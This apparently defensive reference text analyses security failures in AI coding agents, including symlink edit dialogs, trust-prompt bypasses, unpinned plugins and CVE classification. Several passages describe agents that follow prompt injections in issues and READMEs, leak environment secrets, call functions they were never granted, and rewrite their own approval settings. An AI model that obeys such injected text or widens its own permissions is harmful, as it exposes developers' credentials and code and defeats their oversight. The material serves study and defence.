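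| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence → ToolFence (%) | Tasks completed without attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 64.3 | 55.2 → 62.1 |
| MCPTox | 38.1 → 6.1 | 67.2 → 65.4 | 43.4 → 56.2 |
| ASB | 40.2 → 4.2 | 71.5 → 67.2 | 46.3 → 48.4 |
| AgentLAB | 76.3 → 29.4 | 62.4 → 61.1 | 35.1 → 50.3 |

Agents under attack completed more tasks with ToolFence than without it, because an agent can return to the user's task after ToolFence refuses a call. CaMeL, an earlier system that runs each task in its own restricted interpreter, also stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the agent using it completed only 43.1% of tasks when there was no attack. On a subset of 200 AgentDojo cases, CaMeL took 12.95 times as long as the unprotected agent, and ToolFence took 1.63 times as long.

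Removing the argument checks from the system raised the attack success rate on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the model that grants missing capabilities lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. When a model instead judged every call against the request, which is close to what the vendors' reviewers do, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time. In this test, deriving permissions from the task was only slightly safer than reviewing each call. The clearer gain was in speed, with tasks taking 1.8 times the normal runtime instead of 3.6 times.

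In another test, Li and colleagues measured how many of 285 unauthorised calls got through as they added checks. Checking only the tool let through 89%, and all four checks together let through five calls. This result overstates the benefit for real attacks, because the checks on the stage of the task and the number of uses stopped 226 of the calls, and most of these appear to be violations that the researchers had added to test those two checks.

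The main weakness shows up on AgentLAB, where attacks still succeeded 29.4% of the time on Qwen3-max and 38.3% on Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the work, and the reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission. The user never agreed to that permission, so a harmful call made under it is the system's error, not her policy choice. The attacks also weren't adapted to ToolFence, and all four models in the study are well behind current ones.

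Coding agents would be a harder case than most of these benchmarks. A payment tool has a separate field for the recipient, so the recipient is easy to check. A tool such as `run_command` takes one string that can contain an entire program, so fixing its exact value in advance would require knowing every command the setup will need. With more specific tools, the method could help with the README. A capability might allow package names to come from the README but not the server that supplies the packages. Siu and colleagues' formula does not make this distinction.

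The five unauthorised calls that passed every check all came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Li and colleagues regard this as an intrinsic limit of checking where values come from. The user had the authority to name the account and could have refused to, and ToolFence kept to her request, but she didn't know the account was the attacker's.

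## Permission checks that do not do what they say

In the landlord case, the user named the wrong account and ToolFence paid it, as she had approved. Software can also do something other than what the user approved, or act before asking her. If an approval is on record, the result looks like a policy choice, but the fault is in the code that should have applied her decision.

*Takedown*, a 2025 study of eight coding agents, found 15 security issues and separated inadequate product rules from coding errors. For example, a rule that lets an agent write anywhere on the machine is inadequate even if the code applies it correctly. A rule that confines the agent to one folder may be sound, but a coding error can still let the agent write elsewhere. Telling the two apart requires comparing what the vendor promised with what the software did, and vendors and researchers often disagree about what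 was promised.

### An approved edit that changed another file

A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file elsewhere. A program that writes to the link normally changes that file. Developers use links routinely, and attackers have abused them since the early days of Unix.

*GhostApproval*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz published on 8 July 2026, describes tests of six coding agents on repositories containing such links. One link looked like the project's settings file but pointed to the list of keys that grant access to the developer's computer. The README contained an instruction to add a line to the settings file, and an agent that followed it added the attacker's key to the list. The attacker could then log in without a password.

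| Product | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | A prompt with the link's name, before the write | Rejected the report as outside its threat model |
| Cursor | The proposed change under the link's name, before the write | Fixed it in version 3.0 and issued a CVE |
| Antigravity (Google) | A prompt with the link's name, before the write | Fixed it and was considering a CVE |
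| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | An Undo button, after the write | Fixed it and issued a CVE |
| Windsurf (Cognition) | Accept and Reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged the report in June, then went silent |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged the report in February, then went silent |

Wiz writes that the majority of vendors chose to fix the problem, but by its own count three of the six had done so.

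Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked for permission before writing but showed the wrong file. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before the developer answered, though its Reject button suggested that she could still prevent it. It is less clear that Augment broke a rule, because Wiz quotes no promise that the product would ask before writing or stay inside the project. If Augment made no such promise, the rule was inadequate, and the code may have applied it correctly.

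Claude Code's prompt was "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" The model's written reasoning had already identified the file as a symbolic link to Claude's settings, but the dialog left this out. (Wiz attributes another, identically worded remark to both Claude Code and Augment, so its quotations call for some caution.)

### Did the developer consent?

Anthropic told Wiz that the case "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model specifies which attackers, assets and trusted parties a security claim covers. Anthropic reasoned that the user confirms that she trusts a folder before the session starts, and then approves the edit herself.

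A good argument for this position is that a repository the developer has trusted can harm her without any disguised file. According to the security company Adversa AI, Claude Code and three other command-line agents start the MCP servers that a project defines as soon as the developer accepts the trust prompt. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines other ways a project's code can run after she accepts and before she makes her first request. If accepting the trust prompt already lets a stranger's program run on her machine, a misleading edit dialog adds little to the danger.

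But that would make the edit dialog pointless, and Anthropic chose to show one. A developer who had trusted the folder could still refuse the edit, and she had to judge it by the file name. Wiz argues that informed consent requires accurate information, and that consent without it is "formally present but substantively empty".

Her earlier answer about the folder didn't authorize this change, because the file was outside the folder. Users also probably don't understand how much they are accepting. Adversa AI reports that Claude Code's trust dialog doesn't mention MCP servers, and that all four agents preselect the trusting answer, so users can accept by pressing Enter once. Her approval of the edit was therefore not a policy choice, since she didn't know what she was permitting and the software didn't stay within what she approved.

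Wiz presents the dispute as a question of design philosophy and doesn't claim to have settled it. That description fits the question of how far a tool should protect people who open hostile repositories, but not the dialog, which showed one file while the harness wrote to another. The harness can follow the link before it displays the path, and a programmer can test whether it does. This is an implementation flaw, even though the README's instruction was also a prompt injection and the model really did make the call.

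Anthropic's own conduct supports this. Wiz found that Claude Code follows links and warns before writing to sensitive files from version 2.1.173 onward. On 7 July Anthropic said that, after an internal review, it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, released on 5 February. Wiz submitted its report nine days after that release and lists version 2.1.42 for its finding, although that version should have had the warning. Neither company explains the discrepancy, but perhaps the warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested. If Anthropic's date is right, then by the time it told Wiz that the case was out of scope, it had already decided that users should see where an edit leads.

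The same flaw could explain the upload in the log. The developer might have approved the upload of a file called `test_report.txt` that was really a link to her secrets file. To find out, the investigator needs to know what the dialog displayed and where the path led at that moment. A record that she clicked "approve" doesn't include this information.

### Commands that ran before the trust question

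Cursor's command-line agent can work in a worktree, a copy of the project's files separate from the developer's own. A new worktree has no build output, so Cursor runs a setup step by default. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Manifold Security found that this step passed commands from a file in the repository straight to a shell before Cursor asked the developer whether she trusted the repository.

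The commands also ran outside the sandbox, because Cursor's code disabled it for this step regardless of the sandbox setting.

Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* says that Workspace Trust, when enabled, "prevents malicious repositories from automatically executing code", though the statement was about a separate problem on Windows, not the worktree feature. In October 2025, Cursor's documentation listed Workspace Trust as off by default in its editor and advised people to open untrusted repositories in a basic text editor instead. The command-line agent does ask users whether they trust a repository, but there is little point in asking if the repository's commands have already run.

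Manifold reported the problem on 20 July 2026. On 23 July, Cursor released a build that runs the setup commands only after the trust question. On 29 July, it closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact. It published no advisory to tell users about the flaw and didn't list the build in its July changelog.

According to Manifold, Cursor gave two reasons for closing the report. One was that the attack works only if the user clones or opens a hostile repository. Manifold replied that people use the product to work on cloned repositories. It added that the same condition applied to CVE-2025-64109, an earlier Cursor flaw rated 8.8 out of 10, which let a file in the same directory of the repository start an attacker's server when the user opened the project. Cursor added the worktree feature five months after fixing that flaw.

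Cursor's other reason was that the report did not demonstrate a bypass of workspace trust. This is true in the narrow sense that nobody overrode the developer's answer, because she had not yet given one. But she was exposed whether she would have answered "yes" or "no", so the trust question did not protect her. Unless Cursor told users that setup commands were exempt, this is an implementation flaw.

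Manifold is the only public source for both reasons, and Infosecurity Magazine was still waiting for Cursor's comment when it published. A company can also change a behaviour as a precaution without accepting that it was a vulnerability, and whether a report qualifies under a bug-bounty programme is a separate matter. But without a published advisory, users of older builds who never saw the report have no particular reason to update.

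The sandbox problem is easier to classify. A developer may trust a repository and still want its commands isolated in case she is wrong, so a sandbox setting that does nothing is still a flaw even if she said she trusted the repository. Manifold said that the sandbox problem remained in current builds.

The harness read a command from a file and ran it without involving the model or treating the command as the model's tool call, so the command was neither a forged call nor the result of prompt injection. If the developer's secrets file was uploaded this way, the investigator would find no trace of the upload in the model's input or output, and the agent's log of tool calls might not record it either.

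Worktrees also have a different kind of weakness, one of design. In *Parallel agents writes to the root repository instead of the worktree*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that agents had edited the main copy of a project instead of keeping to their worktrees. The reply explained that isolation "relies on instructions in the system prompt, not on tool-level restrictions". The harness had no check that could fail, because the design depended on the model to follow an instruction. The reply endorsed the user's proposal that the file-writing tools reject paths outside the worktree.

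### Functions that the developer never granted

A developer who connects a model to her program sends the model's provider a list of the tools it may use. In *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem*, Czapla (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 called a function he hadn't granted it. He was working in solveit, a programming environment in which users choose which functions a model may call. The model guessed the arguments, the function existed in his session, and the client (the software on his side that receives the model's reply) ran it.

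He reproduced the problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The list of tools the model had permission to use contained only one, which read web pages. The program also contained a harmless test function called `read_secret`, which was not on the list. A user message told the model that it could use `read_secret`, and a second message asked it to. The model wrote the call, the provider's interface returned it, and the client ran it.

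For this demonstration, Czapla had switched off the check that his library normally makes. The result therefore shows that a model can request a function outside its list and that the provider may pass the request on, but not that any particular product would run the function. The evidence for a real failure is the original incident in solveit, where nobody had disabled anything for a test.

The behaviour was erratic. Opus 4.6 refused when Czapla added an exclamation mark to the first message, then made the call again when he changed the name of the code module mentioned in it. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in about half of its attempts. Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast tried to call a forbidden function after he had put an invented, apparently successful call to it in their history. (This planted call was used to persuade the model, whereas the planted calls in Strands ran without the model's involvement.)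 These trials were small and informal, so they give little evidence of how often such calls occur. But they show why a developer can't rule out the problem just because the model declines a few test prompts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 called only the tools on its list, because OpenAI by default restricts generation to valid calls to those tools. But it still used them badly. Given the same invented history, it called the web-page tool with an empty address in one run, and in another it kept fetching a placeholder page until it had used up its calls.

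### The provider's duty and the developer's

Czapla argues that a provider whose interface accepts a list of tools should enforce it, and that developers reasonably expect this. Anthropic's documentation said that the automatic setting lets Claude decide "whether to call any provided tools or not". This describes a choice left to the model and doesn't state that the service blocks calls to other tools, though a reader could take it to mean that the model can call only the provided ones. A provider that doesn't enforce the list should at least say so plainly, since developers can't see its validation code.

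Enforcement need not add much delay. Czapla proposes that the provider blank out any tool name that isn't on the list, so that the client receives an error it can handle. Restricting generation in advance is slower. When he tried Anthropic's version, 15 tools took about a minute to prepare and doubled the response time, and the service rejected his set of 20. He reported the problem to Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models.

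Whatever the providers do, the developer must also check permissions, because the provider returns only a request and her client determines which function runs. The client should refuse to run any function she hasn't granted. The risk arises when it looks up the requested name among all the functions available in the program, or among everything a connected MCP server offers. In another of Czapla's examples, he let Claude Sonnet use GitHub's MCP tools only to list issues, but the model called a different tool and obtained his email address.

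A check in the client also covers calls that the provider never sees, such as those planted in stored history. It would stop a planted call to an ungranted function but still allow one to a granted function. Answer.AI, which makes solveit, added the check to three of its libraries with a few lines of code in each.

If the list of granted functions was meant as a limit, a client that runs a function not on it has an implementation flaw. The provider's failure to filter the function's name is a flaw only if the provider promised to filter it. Otherwise, it is a missing safeguard. The distinction matters to developers who rely on the list for security. For example, a developer might leave a secrets tool off the list to keep secrets from an agent that reads web pages. If her client ignores the list, an injected instruction only has to name the tool correctly to have a chance of reaching the secrets.

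### Pinned plugins that the agents did not verify

Users can extend coding agents with plugins from online marketplaces. To prevent a plugin from changing after its review, a marketplace pins it to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code. A user who installs a pinned plugin agrees to run that snapshot.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company Air Security found a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned snapshot but didn't check what they received. Git, the program that stores and retrieves the code, lets people choose names for lines of development, and a chosen name can look exactly like a commit hash. The first three agents could therefore retrieve other code under the pinned name and report a normal installation. Gemini CLI made a different mistake with the same result.

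An attacker had to control the plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and altering it later or by taking over someone else's. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and that each update repeated the unchecked step. When the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the attacker's code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without their doing anything new.

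The rule here is exact because a pin either matches the installed code or it doesn't. Constantin describes the fix as a single line that compares the two and stops if they differ. The user had chosen a reviewed version and received a different one, so the installation, like the hidden edit in GhostApproval, was not the user's policy choice.

Air Security built working exploits for all four agents. Its assessment of the danger deserves some caution because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it describes as unaffected. The attack depends on where the plugin's code is stored, since GitHub refuses names that look like commit hashes, but Bitbucket and privately run Git servers accept them.

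The vendors responded differently:

| Agent | Response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google declined to fix it because it is retiring the product |

According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub responded that its platform prevents anyone from creating the misleading names. The researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories stored elsewhere. GitHub's rule protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but a Copilot user who installs a plugin from another host still relies on the agent to check the pin, which it doesn't do.

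Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, which has no plugin pinning of this kind. A company may stop maintaining a product, but that doesn't mean its users have chosen to accept the flaw, especially those who haven't heard about it.

A pin can also work as specified and still protect less than the user assumes. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an administrator's workstation running an MCP server pinned to one release. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that over five weeks the server had run with 15 different sets of dependencies, the other packages a program needs to work. The server's own release stayed the same, but 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including one that handles encryption.

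The launcher had fetched the pinned release each time, but the pin did not cover the release's dependencies. Whenever the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it selected them again without using the project's lock file, which lists exact packages with a hash for each. An attacker who briefly took over one of those dependencies could have run code with the server's access, and servers on that machine were connected to the company's firewall and other security systems.

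This fits the *Takedown* study's category of inadequate rules better than its category of coding errors. The administrator did not choose it knowingly, since the configuration named an exact version and gave little reason to suspect that most of the code could still change. The servers' own installation instructions often contributed to the problem. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that, for 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installed or rebuilt the server.

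Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file and starting it directly. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their packages always matched the original list. However, a frozen server also stops receiving security fixes. One of the five already had 40 packages older than those the launcher would have fetched that day. Lagermann's team checks the servers it maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if it finds any.

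## Attacks that combine several causes

The hidden edit in GhostApproval needed both an instruction in a README and a dialog that showed the wrong file. Many incidents with agents have this form. An injection starts the incident, a faulty check lets the call through, and a broad permission increases the damage. Calling the incident "prompt injection" is accurate, but a vendor may conclude that nothing can be done until models improve, and leave the check as it is. If the incident is reported as a "permission bypass" instead, the vendor may fix the check but leave the agent with access that an attacker can misuse through the next injection.

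It is better to classify each cause separately. Suppose the README contained an instruction to upload the secrets file, and the model wrote the call. The developer's settings required approval for network access, but the harness didn't request it. The agent could read the file because it ran under her account. The log shows only one line, but the incident involved a design weakness, an implementation flaw and a permission that she may or may not have chosen to grant.

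### A procedure for classifying each link

The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard.

1. State the harm exactly, then list the events and conditions it depended on.
2. Ask the three questions about each link: whether the model produced the call, whose instructions shaped it, and who permitted it and whether the software enforced that permission as stated. Then classify the link as an implementation flaw, a design weakness or a policy choice. If a link involves no tool call, only the question about permission applies.
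3. Imagine that someone had repaired this link and nothing else. Would the harm still have occurred?

If the harm needed every link, then

harm = L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ L₃,

and repairing any one of them prevents it. This is the case for the upload. A model that ignored the paragraph wouldn't have made the call, a working check would have let the developer refuse it, and an agent without access to the file would have had nothing to send.

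The test therefore gives the same result for all three links, so it can't be used to assign blame. It doesn't even separate faults from innocent conditions, since the upload also wouldn't have happened if the developer had never downloaded the repository. Blame depends on what each party had promised, what it knew and what it could have changed.

The test is more useful for finding repairs that would achieve nothing. Suppose the data could have left through either of two channels, E₁ and E₂. Then

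harm = L₁ ∧ (E₁ ∨ E₂),

where ∨ means "or". Closing one channel leaves the other open, so neither is necessary by itself. An investigator has to try repairing such links together as well as one at a time.

An analyst also has to decide whether to assume that the attacker would react. She should keep the attacker's actions as they were when explaining a past incident, but assume that the attacker will try something else when choosing a repair.

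### The Claude Code GitHub Action

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a code repository, such as when someone opens an issue (a bug report or request). Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs Claude in these jobs to sort issues or review code. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so the agent may read a stranger's text while it has access to credentials that allow changes to the project.

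RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, showed in *Poisoning Claude Code* how one issue could give an outsider control of a repository. He published the report on 1 June, after Anthropic had fixed the problems.

Anthropic's documentation said that only users with write access to the repository could start the agent. A copy of Anthropic's *Security* guide from November 2025 adds that GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts, could not start it by default. But the code accepted any account whose name ended in "[bot]", whatever its permissions. Anyone can register a GitHub App, and it can open issues on a public repository even if no administrator has installed it there. When a user mentioned Claude by name, a second check confirmed that the user was human, but jobs that started automatically had no such check.

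The text of the issue was written to look like an error message, and Claude tried to recover by following the instructions in it. Those instructions led Claude to read its own environment variables, the values a program receives when it starts. Claude then copied them into the public issue. The variables contained secrets, including credentials for requesting a signed proof of the job's identity. Anthropic's server exchanges that proof for a token with write access to the repository, and an attacker with the credentials could make the exchange from outside.

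Anthropic's own repository for the Action ran a similar job, so an attacker could have altered the Action and reached every project that used it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in his own test repositories and that there is no public sign that anyone has used this path against a live target.

Claude produced all the tool calls, so none were forged, though the attacker's text shaped them. In the final step, the attacker presented stolen credentials directly to a server, without a tool call. An investigator reading the model's output would find the theft but not the takeover.

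The table takes the harm to be a stranger changing the code, in a repository whose owner had not opened the agent to outsiders.

| Link | Classification | If this link alone were repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The check let any GitHub App start the agent | Implementation flaw | The attack fails |
| Claude followed the text of the issue | Design weakness | The attack fails |
| A guard against reading the environment failed | Implementation flaw | The attack fails |
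| The environment held credentials that led to write access | Design weakness | The attack fails |
| The agent could edit public issues | Policy choice by the repository's owner | This version fails, but a public summary of the job offered another way out |
| The resulting token covered more than the Action needed | Policy choice, if the owner knew | The attack succeeds but does less damage |

The attack needed all four links, but Anthropic is most clearly at fault for the first. The code broke a rule that Anthropic had published, and Anthropic was able to fix it within four days of the report. Nobody could have made Claude immune to injected text in that time. The fourth link resembles Hardy's compiler, in that one program combined its own authority with a stranger's input.

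The last cause, the app's broad permissions, made the harm worse but was not necessary for it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the Action relies on permission to change code, issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic's GitHub App can also write to other things, including the files that define automated jobs. An owner who installs the app must accept all of these permissions, although she can create a narrower app instead. A narrower app would have limited the damage, but the attacker could still have changed the code.

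### The same harm without the faulty check

Some owners deliberately let anyone start the agent by setting `allowed_non_write_users: "*"`. Anthropic warned in its documentation that this setting was a significant security risk, suitable only for jobs with extremely limited permissions. But Anthropic used it in its own job for sorting issues and in a published example that many projects copied. Repairing the faulty check would not have protected these projects, because strangers didn't need to get past it.

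Anthropic repaired the check on 16 January 2026. On 17 February, according to RyotaK, attackers exploited a similar open configuration at Cline, which makes a coding agent. They used a prompt injection in an issue title to steal a token for publishing software packages, then used the token to release an unauthorised version of Cline. The Hacker News reports that this version only installed another, harmless agent and was available for about eight hours.

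Probably not everyone who used the setting had made a policy choice. An owner who read the warning and then wrote the setting herself probably had. But a comment in Anthropic's example said the setting was required for outsiders to create issues, which made it look routine. RyotaK also points out that the supposedly limited permission to change issues let an attacker edit or delete other people's issues. The job also published a summary of Claude's work by default, where anyone could read it. Someone who copied the official example could easily have missed these risks, and much of the fault therefore lies with the example.

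The permission to edit issues also allowed an attacker to combine two jobs. The attacker could use the open job to steal a token for editing issues, wait for a maintainer to write an issue that started a more privileged job, and change the issue's text before Claude read it. The second job's access check correctly confirmed that a trusted person had opened the issue, but it did not check who had written the text that Claude received.

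Anthropic made the Action ignore text edited after the job had started, turned off the public summary by default, and removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude launches. Each fix blocked one attack route, and researchers soon found gaps related to two of the fixes.

Microsoft (2026) found that commands ran in an isolated process without the secrets, but Claude's tool for reading files ran inside the main process, which still had them. The injected text described the task as a compliance review and had Claude shorten the stolen key. As a result, neither the model's training nor GitHub's scanner for leaked keys stopped the attack. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive system files on 5 May, six days after Microsoft's report.

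The other gap concerned late edits. Sood explains in *Claude Code Action Bug* that in version 1.0.185 the permission check and the filter for late text relied on different events. As a result, Jha writes in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, a collaborator who was allowed to sort issues but not to start Claude could add text to a run that a maintainer had authorised. The maintainer did approve the run, but that approval didn't cover text that someone else added later.

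Microsoft recommends that an automated job never combine untrusted input, tools that can reach secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. It calls this the Agents Rule of Two. Owners who follow the rule are in effect applying the repair test in advance, to links they can remove without waiting for a better model. The rule is close to Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers damage an agent can do without sending data out.

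A job that reads strangers' issues and edits them already has two of the rule's three properties, so its tools must not be able to reach any secret. But as RyotaK notes, the Action can't run without an Anthropic API key, which is a secret. An issue-sorting job open to anyone would therefore comply only if none of Claude's tools could reach that key, and Microsoft's finding shows how easily a vendor can overlook a tool that can.

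### An approval setting written by the attacker

CVE-2025-53773 is a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains that Copilot could edit a project's files without asking, including the file that held the editor's settings for the project. An experimental setting in that file could turn off all confirmation prompts. Injected text could lead Copilot to add that setting and then run any command without the developer's approval. Rehberger reported the problem on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August.

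The official description, which Debian's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces, calls this "command injection", a failure to neutralise special characters in a command. Escaping characters, the fix this label suggests, would not have solved the problem, because both the edit and the command were genuine, well-formed calls.

The first link was that the model followed the injected text, which is the usual design weakness. The second was that edits took effect before anyone reviewed them. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that this was intentional, because the agent was meant to change several files step by step. The developer saw buttons to keep or undo each change, but the file on disk had already changed, so "keep" did nothing. The third link was that the agent could write to the file that controlled its own permissions. The second and third links are also design weaknesses,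 since the software worked as built. Rehberger likewise calls an agent's ability to change its own settings a design flaw.

The last link in the causal chain is easy to misclassify. The command ran without a prompt because the settings didn't require one, and the harness applied them correctly. An investigator who looks only at the settings would attribute the harm to the developer's choice of full access.

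But the attacker chose this value, and the developer didn't know about the change or have a chance to refuse it. The permission was therefore part of the attack rather than her policy choice. Copilot's involvement doesn't change this, because it had no authority to widen its own permissions.

Copilot writes under the developer's account, so the file's owner on disk doesn't show whether Copilot or the developer changed the setting. The investigator should look for the edit in the agent's log and check whether it came just before the first command that ran without a prompt. If the setting was weeks old and the agent had never touched the file, the developer may have switched it on herself, or it may have come with the repository. In either case, the attacker didn't need Copilot to make the edit, so stopping Copilot from changing its settings wouldn't have prevented the command.

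Removing the experimental setting would have stopped Rehberger's demonstration, but an attacker could have used other files. In GitHub's account, the researcher had Copilot change how the editor started an MCP server, and the editor launched a program of his choice before he could review the edit. Rehberger lists more such files, including the settings of other agents that share the project. Requiring approval for edits to all such files is a better repair than removing any one setting because it blocks all these routes.

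A user may have knowingly allowed part of such an attack. An advisory on GitHub for Roo Code, another coding agent, describes an attack that worked only if the user had turned on automatic approval for file edits. Injected text could then make the agent write settings or tasks that ran when the user next opened the project. The user chose to allow edits, but probably did not mean to let a stranger run programs. Roo Code's developers treated the two permissions as different and made the agent ask before writing to these files, even when the user had approved other edits in advance.

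VS Code also began to require confirmation for sensitive files, which changed how later failures should be classified. No rule had stopped Copilot from editing its own settings before the fix, but any way around the new rule was an implementation flaw. GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) describes a bypass from that November, in which the check didn't protect newly created files as it did existing ones.

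*RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat* (ahacker1, May 2026) reported another attack, in which the patch tool had a gap between checking an edit and making it. The attack began when a maintainer clicked a button that passed an issue's description to Copilot. The danger to the developer was much the same as in 2025, but programmers now had a specific rule to test the code against.

The confirmation has limits even when it works as intended. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the confirmation doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it.

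## How vendors and vulnerability registries draw the line

Microsoft's warning about VS Code also affects how the company can answer a bug report. Once a vendor has documented a safeguard's limits, it can describe harm beyond those limits as expected behaviour. Researchers often disagree, and whether the public gets a record of the problem then depends on written rules.

The main public record of vulnerabilities is the CVE catalogue. The CVE Program authorises organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign CVE numbers. Many CNAs are vendors, who rule on reports about their own products. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*.

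### What the CVE Program counts

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also requires conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

A forged call fits this easily. AWS's statement that tools run only as a result of model reasoning is an explicit policy, and a forged call violates it. An implicit policy is also enough, which matters for products whose documentation includes few guarantees. Cursor's users could reasonably expect to be asked whether they trusted a repository before its commands ran, even if nobody had written that down.

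An injection that changes only the wording of an answer usually falls outside the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. The program tells CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to disregard behaviour without a security impact, and gives an increase in the attacker's access as an example of an impact. An injection can qualify without leaking anything, because the definition includes impacts on integrity. For example, the hidden instructions that made Copilot alter a Word document changed the user's own data. Microsoft's lack of a complete mitigation wouldn't rule out a CVE number, since CNAs should assign them whether or not a fix exists.

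Whether a setting counts as a vulnerability depends largely on who chose it. A CNA should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation or causes surprising behaviour that the vendor barely documents. It may make an exception for a default that is widely known and consistently well documented. If an authorised user changes a setting whose effect is well documented or commonly understood, the CNA should not record a vulnerability. This last rule clearly covers full access in Claude Code or Codex.

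Claude Code's auto mode is harder to classify. It is now the default, so a CNA could ask whether that default is insecure. But CNAs should not count the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Anthropic describes its classifier as best-effort, which closely fits that exclusion. Misjudging one upload in ten would make the classifier imperfect in this sense, but failing to call it for uploads at all would be a vulnerability in the harness.

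The rules also help decide which product gets the CVE number. When a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product, it gets its own number if the other product can be used securely. Otherwise, one number covers all the vulnerable products. A developer who uses Strands can keep the message history on her server, so under this rule each vulnerable application that doesn't do so would get its own number. AWS's CVE fits the rule because it concerns AWS's own managed service.

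Language models raise the same question. An application can use a model securely on a stranger's text if it gives the model no tools or data that could cause harm. By that reasoning, the numbers belong to applications that fail to do this, and not to the model they share. (The rule speaks of functionality and specifications and doesn't mention models, so this is an extrapolation.)

People working on the CVE Program's guidance for AI have tended toward the same view. The CVE Board (2024) minutes mention a blog post on AI, planned as the first in a series on what is in scope. By October 2025, a working group had drafted a playbook that covered prompt injection. According to the CVE Board (2025) minutes, the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The current rules forbid CNAs from deciding whether to assign a CVE ID solely on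 the basis that a product uses AI.

NVIDIA argues that models should be kept out of the CVE catalogue altogether. It sorts most proposed CVEs for models into faults in the surrounding software, tampering with weights or training data, and statistical behaviour such as susceptibility to adversarial input. It would record software faults against the software, track tampering through supply-chain security, and leave application designers to deal with statistical behaviour.

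The argument is weakest on statistical behaviour. A fault that appears only some of the time can still be a vulnerability. An attack on a race condition, for example, works only if two events happen in the right order. OpenAI has also published a ranking of roles for its gpt-oss models, and a model that treats a tool message as the user's words violates that ranking. The better reason for leaving such failures out is that OpenAI trained the models to follow the ranking but, as far as its format guide shows, never guaranteed that they would.

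That could change, because the CVE Program allows CNAs to recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change. It gives the example of protocols that send data unencrypted, which people once accepted. If models that reliably separate instructions from data become common, a vendor that ships a model that can't may find it harder to argue that injection is unavoidable.

### Names for the underlying mistake

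A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists types of mistake instead of individual cases. It uses "weakness" more broadly than in "design weakness", to include ordinary coding errors. The non-profit MITRE maintains the list and added prompt injection as CWE-1427 in November 2024.

MITRE's *CWE-1427* defines the weakness as a mistake in how a product builds its prompts, which leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. This definition fits forged control tokens better than persuasion, because a correctly labelled README can persuade a model even if the prompt contains no error.

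MITRE notes on its CWE-1427 page that the root cause may be a different weakness if a product builds prompts from third-party sources it shouldn't have trusted, as can happen with indirect injection. A forged call that never reaches a model doesn't fit CWE-1427. INCIBE lists the MCP Inspector vulnerability under the much older category of missing authentication.

MITRE classes CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection, and its advice is limited in the same way as that label was for Copilot's settings file. MITRE rates sanitising input as highly effective. Its first example is a program that asks a model to compare two CWE entries. The program should receive two identifiers in a fixed format, so a short check can stop the attack by rejecting anything else. No such check could work for a README, which can legitimately contain almost any sentence.

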